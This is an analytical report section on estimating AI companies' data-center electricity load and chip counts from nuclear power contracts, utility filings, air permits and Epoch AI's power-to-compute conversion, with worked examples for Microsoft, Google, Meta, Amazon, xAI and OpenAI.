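The size of a nuclear contract may reflect the size of the reactor more than the buyer's needs. Utility Dive reports that, according to Constellation, running a reactor below its rated power for long periods risks extra vibration and wear. An owner therefore has good reason to sell the reactor's whole output, regardless of how much one buyer's data centers need.

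Nuclear deals also differ in whether they add electricity to the grid and whether they tie the load to a place.

| What the company pays for | New supply? | Earliest date for the power | Location of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a running plant | Little or none | As soon as the contract starts | Usually only a region |
| Expansion of a running plant (an "uprate") | Yes, often under 100 MW per reactor | When the upgrade is finished | Usually only a region |
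| Restart of a closed plant | Yes, a whole reactor | When the plant restarts | A region or a state |
| New reactor | Yes | When construction ends, usually in the 2030s | Often undecided |
| Direct supply to a data center beside a running plant | Little or none | When the connection is ready | The plant's site |

A reactor cannot supply the added power until it is restarted or built, but, as with solar farms, the data center can open earlier and run on power from other plants.

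### Microsoft and the Crane restart

In September 2024, Constellation (2024) announced a 20-year agreement to sell Microsoft the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The 835 MW reactor had closed in 2019 for economic reasons, and Constellation plans to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

According to Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026), filed with FERC, the plant will deliver its full output to the grid. Microsoft is buying the power to help match what its data centers use across the 13 states of the PJM grid, so the contract can't be used to locate a specific data center.

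Some of those data centers already exist. Those in Boydton, Virginia, are in PJM, and their average load of 355 MW in the year to June 2025 equals nearly half of Crane's expected output. Microsoft's worldwide load grew by about 0.8 GW that year, slightly more than Crane would produce. It would therefore be a mistake to record the contract as a planned 835 MW campus.

The contract is better evidence that Microsoft expects to need power in the region for a long time. The law firm Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026) puts the price at about $100 per MWh. At that price, Microsoft would pay about $660 million a year, or $13 billion over 20 years. It could presumably resell power it didn't need, so overestimating its load would cost much less than the full contract price.

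The date when Crane will deliver its full output is also uncertain. Constellation had expected to restart the reactor in 2028 and now expects to do so in the second half of 2027. But PJM found that full delivery depends on new transmission lines, some as far away as West Virginia, that may not be finished until December 2030. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid rights to Crane from an old oil and gas plant near Philadelphia. The transfer could speed up full delivery, but PJM had said that later studies would still determine the date, according to Utility Dive.

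The restart could also be delayed. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) notes that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after starting decommissioning. Three US plants are now trying to do so, but only two have contracts with large technology companies, so a restart alone isn't evidence of a new data center.

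The other contract is Google's, for 615 MW from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due to restart by early 2029. Google plans to use the power for its growing data centers in Iowa, according to Nuclear News' *NextEra expands data center plans* (2025). That narrows the location to one state, compared with 13 for Microsoft's contract, but doesn't identify a specific building.

In an earlier contract that did name a site, Constellation agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with nuclear certificates for up to 35% of the electricity used by one of its data centers in Boydton. If that data center had accounted for all of Boydton's later load, 35% would be about 124 MW. The real figure could be much lower, because Microsoft may have several data centers there. An outsider needs Microsoft's own electricity table as well as the contract to calculate even this upper limit.

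### Google's 3.6 GW from Constellation

On October 6, 2026, Google and Constellation announced agreements that Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026) adds up to nearly 3.6 GW in PJM. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) describes three separate parts:

- a 20-year PPA that supports 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors
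- a 15-year agreement for 2,700 MW from existing plants
- a framework for evaluating new generation, storage and ways to reduce demand at busy times, with no stated capacity.

Only a quarter of the 3.6 GW is therefore new supply. The rest comes from plants that already serve customers in PJM. If Google's new data centers use that power, other customers will have to get theirs from somewhere else.

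However, existing output counts as much as new output when estimating Google's load. At a capacity factor of 90%, the two contracts would supply an average of 3.2 GW, two thirds of the average load of all Google's data centers in 2025. The contracts are good evidence that Google expects a very large load in PJM, but weaker evidence of how much that load will grow, because some of the power could supply data centers Google already runs there.

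Peterson Corio (2026), Google's head of energy, attributes the deal to the company's data-center growth in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*. She expects all 890 MW of the uprates before the end of 2032 but doesn't name a data-center site. World Nuclear News reports that the first uprate is due by 2028.

Peterson Corio's other figures allow a rough timeline for the years between. Google's uprates and restarts should provide nearly 25% of a national goal of 5 GW by 2030, or a little under 1.25 GW. Duane Arnold accounts for 615 MW of that, and uprates in Georgia that Google supports account for about 96 MW. If both are finished by 2030, that leaves a little over 500 MW that should come from the Constellation uprates by then. The rest of those uprates would follow in the next two or three years.

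Matching deals by capacity can cause mistakes. In August 2026, Constellation reported 920 MW of new long-term nuclear contracts, of which about 890 MW was existing output. That 890 MW is separate from Google's 890 MW of uprates. The only buyer Constellation named was Walmart, which is taking 176 MW, mainly to support a distribution center. The other buyers, which are taking about 744 MW in total, could be data-center companies. If one of them announces its contract later, an analyst might count the same power twice.

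### New reactors, options and frameworks

Google's agreement with Kairos Power, a developer of small reactors, is much less certain than its headline capacity suggests. S&P Global describes an October 2024 agreement to develop and buy power from 500 MW of reactors in Tennessee between 2030 and 2035. Pillsbury lists a power purchase contract for only 50 MW of that so far, from a plant due in 2030.

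The buyer in that contract is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility whose grid supplies Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. An analyst who searched only for contracts signed by Google would miss it. The contract specifies a grid, a date and a small amount of power, about 45 MW on average. A reactor of that size could cover only a fraction of a large AI campus, so the 50 MW reflects the size of the first Kairos plant more than Google's load in the two states. The other 450 MW shows that Google is interested in buying more if the technology works.

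Meta's deals also combine existing output with planned capacity. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* gives a total of up to 6.6 GW by 2035 for three agreements from January 2026. That total includes 2,176 MW of existing output and 433 MW of uprates from the power company Vistra, 690 MW from two planned TerraPower reactors, rights to the energy from up to six more with a capacity of 2,100 MW, and up to 1,200 MW from the reactor developer Oklo.

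Only Vistra's 2.6 GW, about 40% of the total, is under PPAs. Meta is funding development of the first two TerraPower reactors and can prepay Oklo for power, but neither TerraPower nor Oklo has built the plants. The table below lists these deals alongside Meta's earlier contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois and Oracle's deal in Wisconsin. MISO is the grid for much of the Midwest.

| Deal | Capacity | Start date | Grid | Status |
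|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 MW, of which 30 MW is new | June 2027 | MISO | 20-year PPA; plant running |
| Meta, Vistra | 2,176 MW existing and 433 MW new | Plants already running; uprates later | PJM | 20-year PPAs |
| Meta, TerraPower | 690 MW, with rights to 2,100 MW more | 2032 to 2035 | Unknown | Development funding and an option |
| Meta, Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW | From 2030, in phases | PJM | Prepayment for planned reactors |
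| Oracle, Point Beach | Unknown share of the plant | Unknown | MISO | Needs approval from Wisconsin's regulator |

Pillsbury's tracker lists the Vistra deal as "2.6 GW + 433 MW of uprates" in its capacity column, although the 2.6 GW already includes the uprates. Adding the two figures would overstate the contract's capacity by a sixth.

Even without the options, Meta's signed PPAs for Clinton and the Vistra plants would provide an average of about 3.4 GW once the uprates are finished. The whole company used an average of 2.1 GW in 2024. Unless Meta plans to replace many of its wind and solar contracts, it must expect its load to grow a great deal.

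The start date of Meta's Clinton contract is poor evidence of when that growth will happen. According to Constellation (2025), the contract begins in June 2027 because it replaces a state program, funded by electricity customers, that has supported the plant. The plant would need a new source of income that month even if Meta weren't building anything. The Nightly's *Meta inks nuclear energy deal with Constellation Energy* reports that Clinton will keep supplying the regional grid and won't power Meta's data centers directly.

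Oracle has agreed to subscribe to part of the output of a plant in Wisconsin, where it is developing a data-center campus in Port Washington. The deal does not specify a number of megawatts, but its location supports the view that Oracle expects a substantial load at the campus. An analyst would need the utility's filings to estimate the size of that load.

Some other deals should not count toward a load estimate yet. Pillsbury lists an agreement between Google and the developer Elementl Power to prepare at least three sites of 600 MW each, with no reactor design or opening date. Equinix, which leases out data-center space, has paid Oklo $25 million in advance for a right of first refusal on 100 to 500 MW, and it can take Oklo stock instead of power. Amazon is paying for early work on 320 MW of small reactors in Washington state, with an option to expand to 960 MW. These payments are small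 compared with the cost of a reactor, so a company can make several of them and later build on only one site, or none.

### Amazon at Susquehanna

A data center connected directly to a power plant has a known location. In March 2024, the power company Talen Energy announced that it had sold Amazon a 960 MW data-center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. Talen would supply the campus "behind the meter", meaning the power would go from the plant to the data center without first entering the public grid.

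Adding a large load at the plant changed how much power it could send to the grid, so PJM had to file with FERC to change the plant's connection agreement. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes the filings, which disclose much more about the load than an ordinary PPA announcement does.

| Date | Filing | What it disclosed about the load |
|---|---|---|
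| April 2021 | Agreement to study changes at the plant | A plan to connect large data centers directly to the reactors |
| February 2023 | Amended connection agreement | Up to 150 MW behind each of two reactors, or 300 MW in all |
| February 2024 | Second amendment | A cut of 148 MW in one reactor's capacity rights |
| June 2024 | Third amendment, which FERC rejected | 480 MW, with changes proposed to allow 960 MW |

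The first filing came almost three years before Talen announced the sale to Amazon. It didn't name Amazon, but a verifier who read it would have known where to look for a large data center.

The most informative number is the 148 MW cut in one reactor's capacity rights, which are the amount a plant may count on delivering to the grid when the grid needs it. The reactor's rights fell from 1,260 MW to 1,099 MW, with 13 MW of the reduction due to the reactor's performance and 148 MW to the data-center load. A plant owner loses income when it gives up these rights, so the cut is strong evidence that Talen was preparing to serve a load of about 148 MW.

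The larger figures, 480 MW and 960 MW, are weaker evidence of Amazon's electricity use. PJM calculated 480 MW as the load the plant could serve without grid upgrades, so that figure reflects transmission limits. The 960 MW was a plan that depended on those upgrades.

None of these numbers is measured load. Exelon and AEP, two utility groups that opposed the amendment, submitted a cost estimate that assumed a load factor of 98%. A 480 MW connection would carry an average of 470 MW at that rate, compared with 394 MW at the 82% that Li estimated for Alibaba's fleet. Exelon and AEP had a reason to assume heavy use, because they were arguing that other customers might have to pay as much as $140 million a year in costs.

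The filings also don't establish what the computers were used for. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* mentions that a bitcoin mine had occupied part of the site, so some of the site's load in 2023 and 2024 may have come from bitcoin mining rather than AI chips.

A data center like this buys its electricity from the plant, so a utility's sales figures would probably omit it, and its connection agreement may be the only public record of its size. PPL, the local utility, told FERC that if a reactor shut down suddenly, a load "previously invisible" to the grid could appear without notice.

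FERC's rejection left the earlier 300 MW limit in place. The plant's owner challenged the decision in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, according to FERC. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon changed their arrangement and signed a contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042, with the power traveling over the public grid. Power Magazine puts deliveries at 840 to 1,200 MW by 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW by 2032, depending on how fast Amazon builds.

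The delivery schedule in Talen's contract with Amazon is better evidence of load than the capacity in most PPAs, because Talen will be the retail supplier for Amazon's data centers and deliveries should follow what the data centers use. Amazon also gave up an option to limit the campus and the contract to 480 MW. The contract and that decision suggest that Amazon expects a load of well over 1 GW in Pennsylvania in the early 2030s.

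The new contract is less informative about location because Amazon can use the power at any of its sites in the state. One of its first two campuses is beside the plant in Salem Township, and the other is in Falls Township. If the campus beside the plant stopped growing at 960 MW, half the contracted power would go elsewhere. Utility Dive reports that the new arrangement doesn't need FERC's approval. It therefore won't produce another set of filings like those from 2021 to 2024.

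Amazon has also committed to minimum purchases that rise through 2032, but missing them may cost it little. If Amazon uses less than the minimum, it pays Talen the difference between the contract price and the market price on the shortfall, up to a cap. Suppose the contract price is $80 per MWh, close to what Talen's revenue forecast implies, and the market price is $70. If Amazon fell 100 MW short for a whole year, it would owe $10 on each of 876,000 MWh, or about $9 million. If the market price were above $80, it would owe nothing. Amazon plans to invest at least $20 billion in Pennsylvania, so a $9 million payment would hardly affect its decision to build.

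## What utility contracts and rate cases reveal

Most data centers buy their electricity from a local utility under an electric service agreement. Unlike most PPAs, this contract specifies the site where the customer will use the power. If the utility needs new power plants or lines to serve the site, it usually has to persuade state regulators that the customer needs them and that other customers won't pay for them. It may do so in a rate case, which sets what customers pay, or in a separate case about whether to build. Either way, the utility has to file evidence about the data center's load, and the public can read some of it.

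### The terms that bear on load

Five terms of an electric service agreement help an analyst estimate load:

- Contracted demand is the most power the utility must be ready to deliver, in megawatts. It limits the site's peak load, not its average.
- The ramp schedule gives the dates on which that limit rises as the customer finishes more buildings.
- The minimum payment is what the customer owes even if it uses little or no electricity.
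- The term is the length of the contract, often with options to renew.
- The exit fee is what the customer owes if it leaves early.

Suppose an agreement's contracted demand rises from 200 MW in 2027 to 600 MW in 2028 and 1,000 MW in 2029. At the load factor of 0.82 that Li estimated for Alibaba's fleet, the site would average about 490 MW in 2028. An analyst who used the headline figure of 1,000 MW for that year would overestimate the average load by a factor of two.

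### How much a minimum payment proves

A company loses little if it announces a data center and then changes its mind, but if it has signed a contract with a minimum payment, it has to keep paying. Meta's first contract for its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, gives an idea of how large those payments can be.

The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building three gas plants to serve the campus. According to Kunkel (2025), an energy consultant who testified for two groups critical of the plan, Entergy first expected the plants to cost $3.2 billion. It designed Meta's minimum monthly charges to cover their yearly costs, apart from fuel, for the contract's 15 years. By then, customers would have paid off 48% of the construction cost. The charges themselves are secret, but an outsider can estimate the part that pays for construction by assuming that Entergy earns a 7% return on the unpaid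 balance:

- Repayment: 48% of $3.2 billion is $1.54 billion.
- Return: 7% a year on an average balance of $2.43 billion is $2.55 billion over 15 years.

The total is about $4.1 billion, or $270 million a year, before maintenance and taxes. If Meta had thought it had only a one-in-four chance of needing the power, its expected loss from signing would have been about $3 billion. The contract is therefore strong evidence that Meta expected to build a very large data center.

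Meta's minimum payment is weaker evidence of the load's exact size. Spread over the plants' 2,262 MW, the payments come to about $12 million a year for each 100 MW. Reuters' *Louisiana utility regulator denies request for probe of Meta data center deal* (2026) puts the project's financing at $27 billion, so a few hundred megawatts of spare supply to avoid running short would cost little by comparison. Unlike Amazon's shortfall payments to Talen, Meta's minimum payment doesn't shrink when market prices rise.

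A minimum payment also proves little if the customer can avoid it. The customer in the Louisiana contract is a Meta subsidiary, which might have few assets of its own. The settlement that Entergy Louisiana filed with regulators, *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), therefore requires guarantees from the parent company and refers to an early termination fee, without giving the amount.

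After Meta changed how it financed the campus, critics doubted that the guarantees in its power contract were enough. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* warns that Meta could leave its four-year lease with the investment firm Blue Owl, and that the public might then have to pay for the plants. Regulators declined to investigate. A short lease makes it easier for Meta to leave the buildings, but it wouldn't by itself cancel the contract's guarantees.

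### Meta's campus in the public file

In October 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to approve the three gas plants. The commission approved them by 4 votes to 1 in August 2025 (Muller, 2025, *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*). In March 2026, Entergy applied to build seven more for a second Meta data center next to the first. The main source for the second contract is the public version of testimony by Burgess (2026), a consultant for the same two groups that Kunkel represented.

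| | First contract | Second contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer named in the filings | Laidley LLC | Evest LLC |
| Length | 15 years, with up to three five-year renewals | 20 years |
| Contracted demand | Redacted | Redacted |
| Gas plants | Three, 2,262 MW in total | Seven, 5,278 MW in total |
| Planned opening of the plants | December 2028 to December 2029 | March 2030 to June 2031 |
| Regulators' decision | Approved in August 2025 | Vote planned for December 16, 2026 |

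Entergy's settlement, which is in the public file, lists six substations on Meta's property, eight 230-kilovolt lines to serve them, and two 500-kilovolt lines, each 30 miles long. A verifier could look for all of these in satellite images and check whether construction was on schedule.

In the public version of Kunkel's testimony, the data center's load in megawatts, its share of Entergy's total load and a comparison with Entergy's largest existing customer on the same rate are blacked out. So is the size of a load increase that Entergy disclosed in February 2025, four months after it applied.

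Some details that Entergy left in the file help date the start of Meta's demand. According to Kunkel, the first contract's initial term ends on November 30, 2041, so a 15-year term would begin in December 2026. That is two years before the first gas plants open, which suggests that Meta planned to start drawing power from Entergy's existing grid. Entergy and Meta were still negotiating when Kunkel testified, so the date may have moved.

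### What outsiders inferred

Many outsiders took the gas plants' capacity to be the size of the data center. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta, Entergy Move To Force Approval For 2.3 Gw A.I. Data Center* (2025) did so in its title. A utility normally needs more capacity than its expected peak load, in case a plant breaks down. If Entergy planned for a 10% margin and relied only on these three plants, 2,262 MW would support a peak of about 2.1 GW.

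The three plants' combined capacity of 2,262 MW gives the right order of magnitude for Meta's load, but the true load could be several hundred megawatts higher or lower. The settlement mentions that Entergy may buy capacity from other suppliers to serve Meta. The strongest evidence against treating plant capacity as load is that Meta's load went up in February 2025 and Entergy proposed more transmission equipment rather than more plant capacity.

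The data center would use about three times as much electricity as New Orleans in a year, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025). The Lens, a local news site, wrote that it would draw twice as much power as the city on a hot summer day. Both can be true because the first compares energy over a year and the second compares peaks. Together they imply that the data center's load factor is one and a half times the city's. If the data center's is 0.85, the city's would be about 0.57, which is plausible for a hot place with heavy summer air conditioning.

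Discussion of the second contract again confused the plants' capacity with the load. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) reports that opponents put Meta's power request at more than 5 GW, which seems to be the capacity of the seven plants. With a 10% margin, the plants would support a peak load of about 4.8 GW, or an average of 3.9 GW at a load factor of 0.82. That average would still be nearly twice what all of Meta used in 2024.

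Burgess's chart of the second contract's ramp is blank in the public version, but the text says that the load should reach its full level in September 2031. The plants' opening dates give some indication of the ramp before then. Entergy plans to have 1,508 MW running by March 2030, 3,016 MW by October and 4,524 MW by December, with the last 754 MW following in June 2031. Meta could use power sooner, because Entergy has a plan for a "bridge period" before all the plants open. The dates are therefore better evidence of when Meta expects to finish the ramp than of when it expects to start.

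### Who has checked Meta's number

Entergy's forecast for the second data center came from Meta. In July 2026, a Louisiana Public Service Commission judge ordered Meta to hand over the analysis behind it. Susan Stevens Miller, the lawyer for the groups that requested the order, told commissioners that Entergy didn't have this information either (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026, meeting transcript). Meta argued that the material was unnecessary and could reveal proprietary information. On August 12, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to cancel the order, WRKF reports.

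The load forecast behind more than $13 billion of infrastructure therefore depends largely on Meta's own claims. The minimum payment gives Meta a reason not to exaggerate wildly, so the strength of that commitment matters to analysts as well as to Entergy's other customers. Burgess considers the collateral in the second contract too weak and recommends security worth at least half the plants' remaining value, or about $6.5 billion when the plants are new.

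The public cannot see the figures Entergy does have. Miller told the commissioners, however, that about 50 experts, lawyers and others in the case could see the confidential material, while 10 people, mostly staff of the two groups, could not. A treaty could give a verifier the same access under a similar promise of confidentiality.

The most valuable record will come later, in the annual reports on Meta's usage, demand and billing that Entergy must give the commission's staff under the settlement for the first contract. The staff may not share these reports, which would give a verifier measured load at a known site, with no need to guess at reserve margins. Entergy must also tell the commission within 30 days if it materially changes the contract.

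Measurements at the gas plants would be a poor guide to the data center's load. The settlement treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers, and Entergy will offer their output to the regional market. The plants could run at high output while the data center was half empty, or sit idle while it drew cheaper power from elsewhere.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published little about the power supply of its Colossus data center in Memphis. One figure became public because of a rule at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies the region's power. Its board must approve any project that needs more than 100 MW, according to the Memphis Flyer. In November 2024, the board approved 150 MW for xAI, as Saad (2024), in *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, reported.

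xAI's contract is with the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which buys its power from TVA. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said that TVA had an "obligation to serve" and could only set conditions, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). One condition was that xAI cut its load when demand on the grid was high. The approval is good evidence of how much grid power xAI could draw, but not that TVA had checked how much it needed.

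The data center also had a source of power beyond the 150 MW. On-site gas turbines were already meeting part of its load before the vote, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'*. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2024) said xAI was running them without permits. An analyst who relied on utility records alone would have missed this part of the load.

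Aerial photographs revealed xAI turbines that did not appear in permits. ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* attributes the discovery to flights commissioned by civil-society groups and reports 20 unpermitted turbines. The NAACP, which appealed against xAI's later air permit, quotes a lawyer who said 35 were installed before the permit was issued. The counts may refer to different dates or include different machines. Neither count is enough to determine the power output, which also depends on the turbine models and how many were running.

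The county health department then issued an air permit for 15 permanent turbines. Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site* names the model and gives a total limit of 247 MW, or about 16.5 MW per turbine. With the 150 MW grid supply, the site could draw at most 397 MW if those were its only two sources. But the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, describes the turbines as emergency backup. If xAI used them only when the grid failed, the site's normal load would be no more than 150 MW. The permit also requires reports twice a year and five years of monitoring records, which a verifier could use to check how often the turbines had run.

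xAI's next data center, Colossus 2, gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's permits would miss them. In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines to replace 27 unpermitted ones, according to Tesla North's *Mississippi Board Grants xAI Permit For 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). The permit went to an affiliate called MZX Tech, so a search for "xAI" might not find it either.

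A turbine count gives only a rough idea of the power supply. If the 41 turbines were the same size as those in Memphis, they would produce about 675 MW, well short of the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. Either some of the turbines are larger or the site has other power, and the turbines' model numbers would be enough to determine which.

### How on-site generation changes the evidence

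A company that generates electricity from gas at its own data center needs no PPA for it, and the power doesn't pass through a utility's meter. An analyst has to look for the equipment, the pollution and the fuel instead.

An air permit usually shows the most a plant may run or emit. It can greatly overstate the load, because a backup generator may run only a few hours a year. A missing permit is also weak evidence that a site has no turbines. The MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities* describes a federal ruling that operators need a state permit before burning gas, and says Mississippi's regulators had not enforced it.

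Unlike ordinary photographs, thermal images can show whether turbines are running. *A different set of rules*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, used a drone with a thermal camera to show more than a dozen unpermitted turbines operating at Southaven. The images cover only the time of the flight, so a verifier would need repeated flights to estimate an average load.

Fuel use is a better measure of output over time. A small gas turbine might turn 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. At that efficiency, generating a steady 100 MW takes about 286 MW of gas, or roughly 23 million cubic feet a day. A gas supplier's bills would show whether the turbines were providing everyday power or only backup.

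How much electricity a given amount of gas produces depends heavily on the equipment. A large plant that also uses the turbines' waste heat can be about 60% efficient, so the same gas would generate about 170 MW. A verifier with both the gas bills and the turbine models could estimate the output fairly well, but companies rarely publish the bills. Verifiers therefore have a greater need for a right to see private records when a company generates a larger share of its own power.

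### Utilities' reports to investors

Publicly traded utilities also tell their shareholders how much data-center load they have signed. Their quarterly reports or presentations often give one total for all data-center customers without naming them. These totals can include contracts whose details are confidential in regulatory filings.

An analyst first has to separate signed contracts from earlier stages. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, has divided its data-center total into two kinds of preliminary authorization and a final stage, signed electric service agreements. Only the signed agreements belong in an estimate of contracted load, and even their total is a sum of maximum demands that some customers may not reach for years.

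Changes in a utility's total contracted demand can sometimes reveal a customer's redacted figure. Suppose a utility reports 6.0 GW of signed contracts in one quarter and 8.2 GW in the next, and its regulator's files show only one large new customer. That customer's contracted demand is probably about 2.2 GW. The method fails if the utility signed several contracts in the same quarter, or if an existing customer raised its demand.

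Securities law gives utilities a reason to be accurate, but they also benefit from emphasizing growth. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026) notes that Entergy's share price rose by more than 8.5% after Meta announced its second Louisiana data center. Analysts should therefore check how each utility defines a signed contract before comparing totals across utilities.

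Adding the totals can also count the same load twice. TVA sells power to the Memphis utility, so both could truthfully include xAI's 150 MW. The totals are also incomplete, since many city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives have no shareholders to report to.

### Code names, nondisclosure agreements and attempts to limit them

Even a public filing is hard to find if it doesn't name the company. The title of Entergy's first application refers only to "a single customer" in north Louisiana. Entergy Louisiana's *Filing notice* (2026), the legal notice for the second application, mentions "a new customer" but omits Meta's name and the load. The project's code name, Evest, is also the name of the subsidiary that signed the contract. Once a filing links a subsidiary to its parent, an analyst can search for the subsidiary's name in land, tax and permit records.

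WBRZ's *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected* reports that 77% of Louisiana's state senators signed nondisclosure agreements about the project at the request of the state's economic development agency. This is strong evidence that the secrecy was widespread, but it doesn't show that all those senators knew the data center's load.

Companies sometimes announce information they have asked others to keep confidential. Days after the judge's order in July 2026, Meta announced that it would more than double the size and energy demand of its Louisiana campus, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Transparency Win* (2026). A company's own announcements are worth checking before an analyst tries to work around a redaction.

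Some local governments have begun to restrict nondisclosure agreements. Big Rapids Township in Michigan has barred its employees and elected officials from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute. Pima County, Arizona, requires full disclosure for 90 days before a public body votes, and its nondisclosure agreements expire when that period begins. Tucson requires developers' documents to be public 90 days before any meeting on a project.

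AI Now also wants states to stop companies from treating a data center's projected and actual energy use as a trade secret. It proposes state reviews of every project that could use 20 MW or more, including those that generate their own power. These reviews would cover a site like xAI's even if it took nothing from the grid. ARI proposes mandatory federal reporting in which a third party would remove identifying details before publication. As with the totals from EIA's planned survey, a verifier couldn't use the published data to determine which site to inspect.

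The dispute in Louisiana is now about whether the public had a fair chance to take part. The commission is considering Entergy's seven plants under a fast-track process that local groups say it adopted without telling the public. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the groups have asked a judge to stop the December 16 vote. Local limits on nondisclosure agreements would not have revealed Meta's load there, because the redacted figures are in a utility's filings with a state regulator. Only the commission, a court or a change in state law could make them public without Meta's and Entergy's consent.

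## Converting power into AI chips and checking the result

An analyst needs to know which chips the power runs to convert megawatts into computing capacity, but few companies disclose this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a way to estimate it and applies the method to five AI developers. OpenAI is the clearest case because it has published a power figure for its whole fleet.

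### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI rents nearly all its computing, so its electricity use appears in other companies' totals. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, published in January 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave its computing capacity as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Friar (2026) used these figures to argue that OpenAI's revenue grows in step with its computing. She doesn't say whether they include cooling.

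Epoch AI treats them as year-end figures and converts the latest one in five steps:

1. Decide what the gigawatts measure. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power and 10% on the power of whole buildings, in which case it divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7.
2. Allow up to 50 MW either way for rounding, and a further margin for mistakes in OpenAI's own count. The median after both steps is 1,950 MW.
3. Divide each year's added power among chip types according to what Nvidia sold, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use.
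4. Divide each type's share by its watts per chip. This is the server's rated power per chip, raised by about 14% for network switches and other equipment.
5. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents and add them up.

The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

In the third step, Epoch AI weights chip sales by the power each chip needs. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s. That gives 40,000 of each, the same one-to-one ratio as in Nvidia's sales.

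Epoch AI reads the 1.9 GW as IT power for two reasons. Technology companies usually quote capacity that way, and reading it as total facility power would give OpenAI a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100-equivalents. The second reason is weak evidence because it involves choosing an input to get an answer that looks right. The fleet would also be that small only if OpenAI's data centers were very inefficient. At Microsoft's average PUE of 1.17, it would still be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

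The mix of chips matters more, because Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, from its Blackwell generation, do far more computing per watt than the older H100. The 1.3 GW that OpenAI added in 2025 would have run about 0.9 million H100-equivalents if it had all gone to H100s, or 1.6 million if it had all gone to GB200s. Epoch AI's totals imply about 1.4 million, assuming OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers. If they received Blackwell chips earlier than most, the estimate is too low.

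The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare how much computing one megawatt of IT power supports. Trainium2 is Amazon's own AI chip, and TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's.

| Chips | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
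| Google's TPUs, average | Varies | Varies | 1,009 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | Varies | Varies | About 890 |

An analyst has to use the same measure of power throughout. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts only the chips' rated power, and a data center draws roughly twice as much in total. Dividing a site's IT power by the H100 chip's 700 watts would double the estimated number of chips.

The H100-equivalent is an approximate unit. Chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and software, so two fleets with the same total may not serve users equally well. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck.

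### Checking the estimate against spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates its spending rate at the end of 2025 and divides that by the going price of an hour on a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6% below the estimate from power.

If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, a rough correction for growth within the year puts its spending rate at about $24 billion a year by the end of December. Renting 1.64 million H100-equivalents around the clock for that amount would require an average price of about $1.70 an hour for each, which is reasonable for long contracts at the time.

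The two methods share very little, since one depends on watts per chip and the other on dollars per hour. A mistake in Nvidia's server ratings would therefore affect only the power estimate. But the close match is partly luck. The spending method has an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million H100-equivalents, and its estimate for the end of 2024 was 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from power. The comparison is good evidence against a twofold error, but not against one of 20% or 30%.

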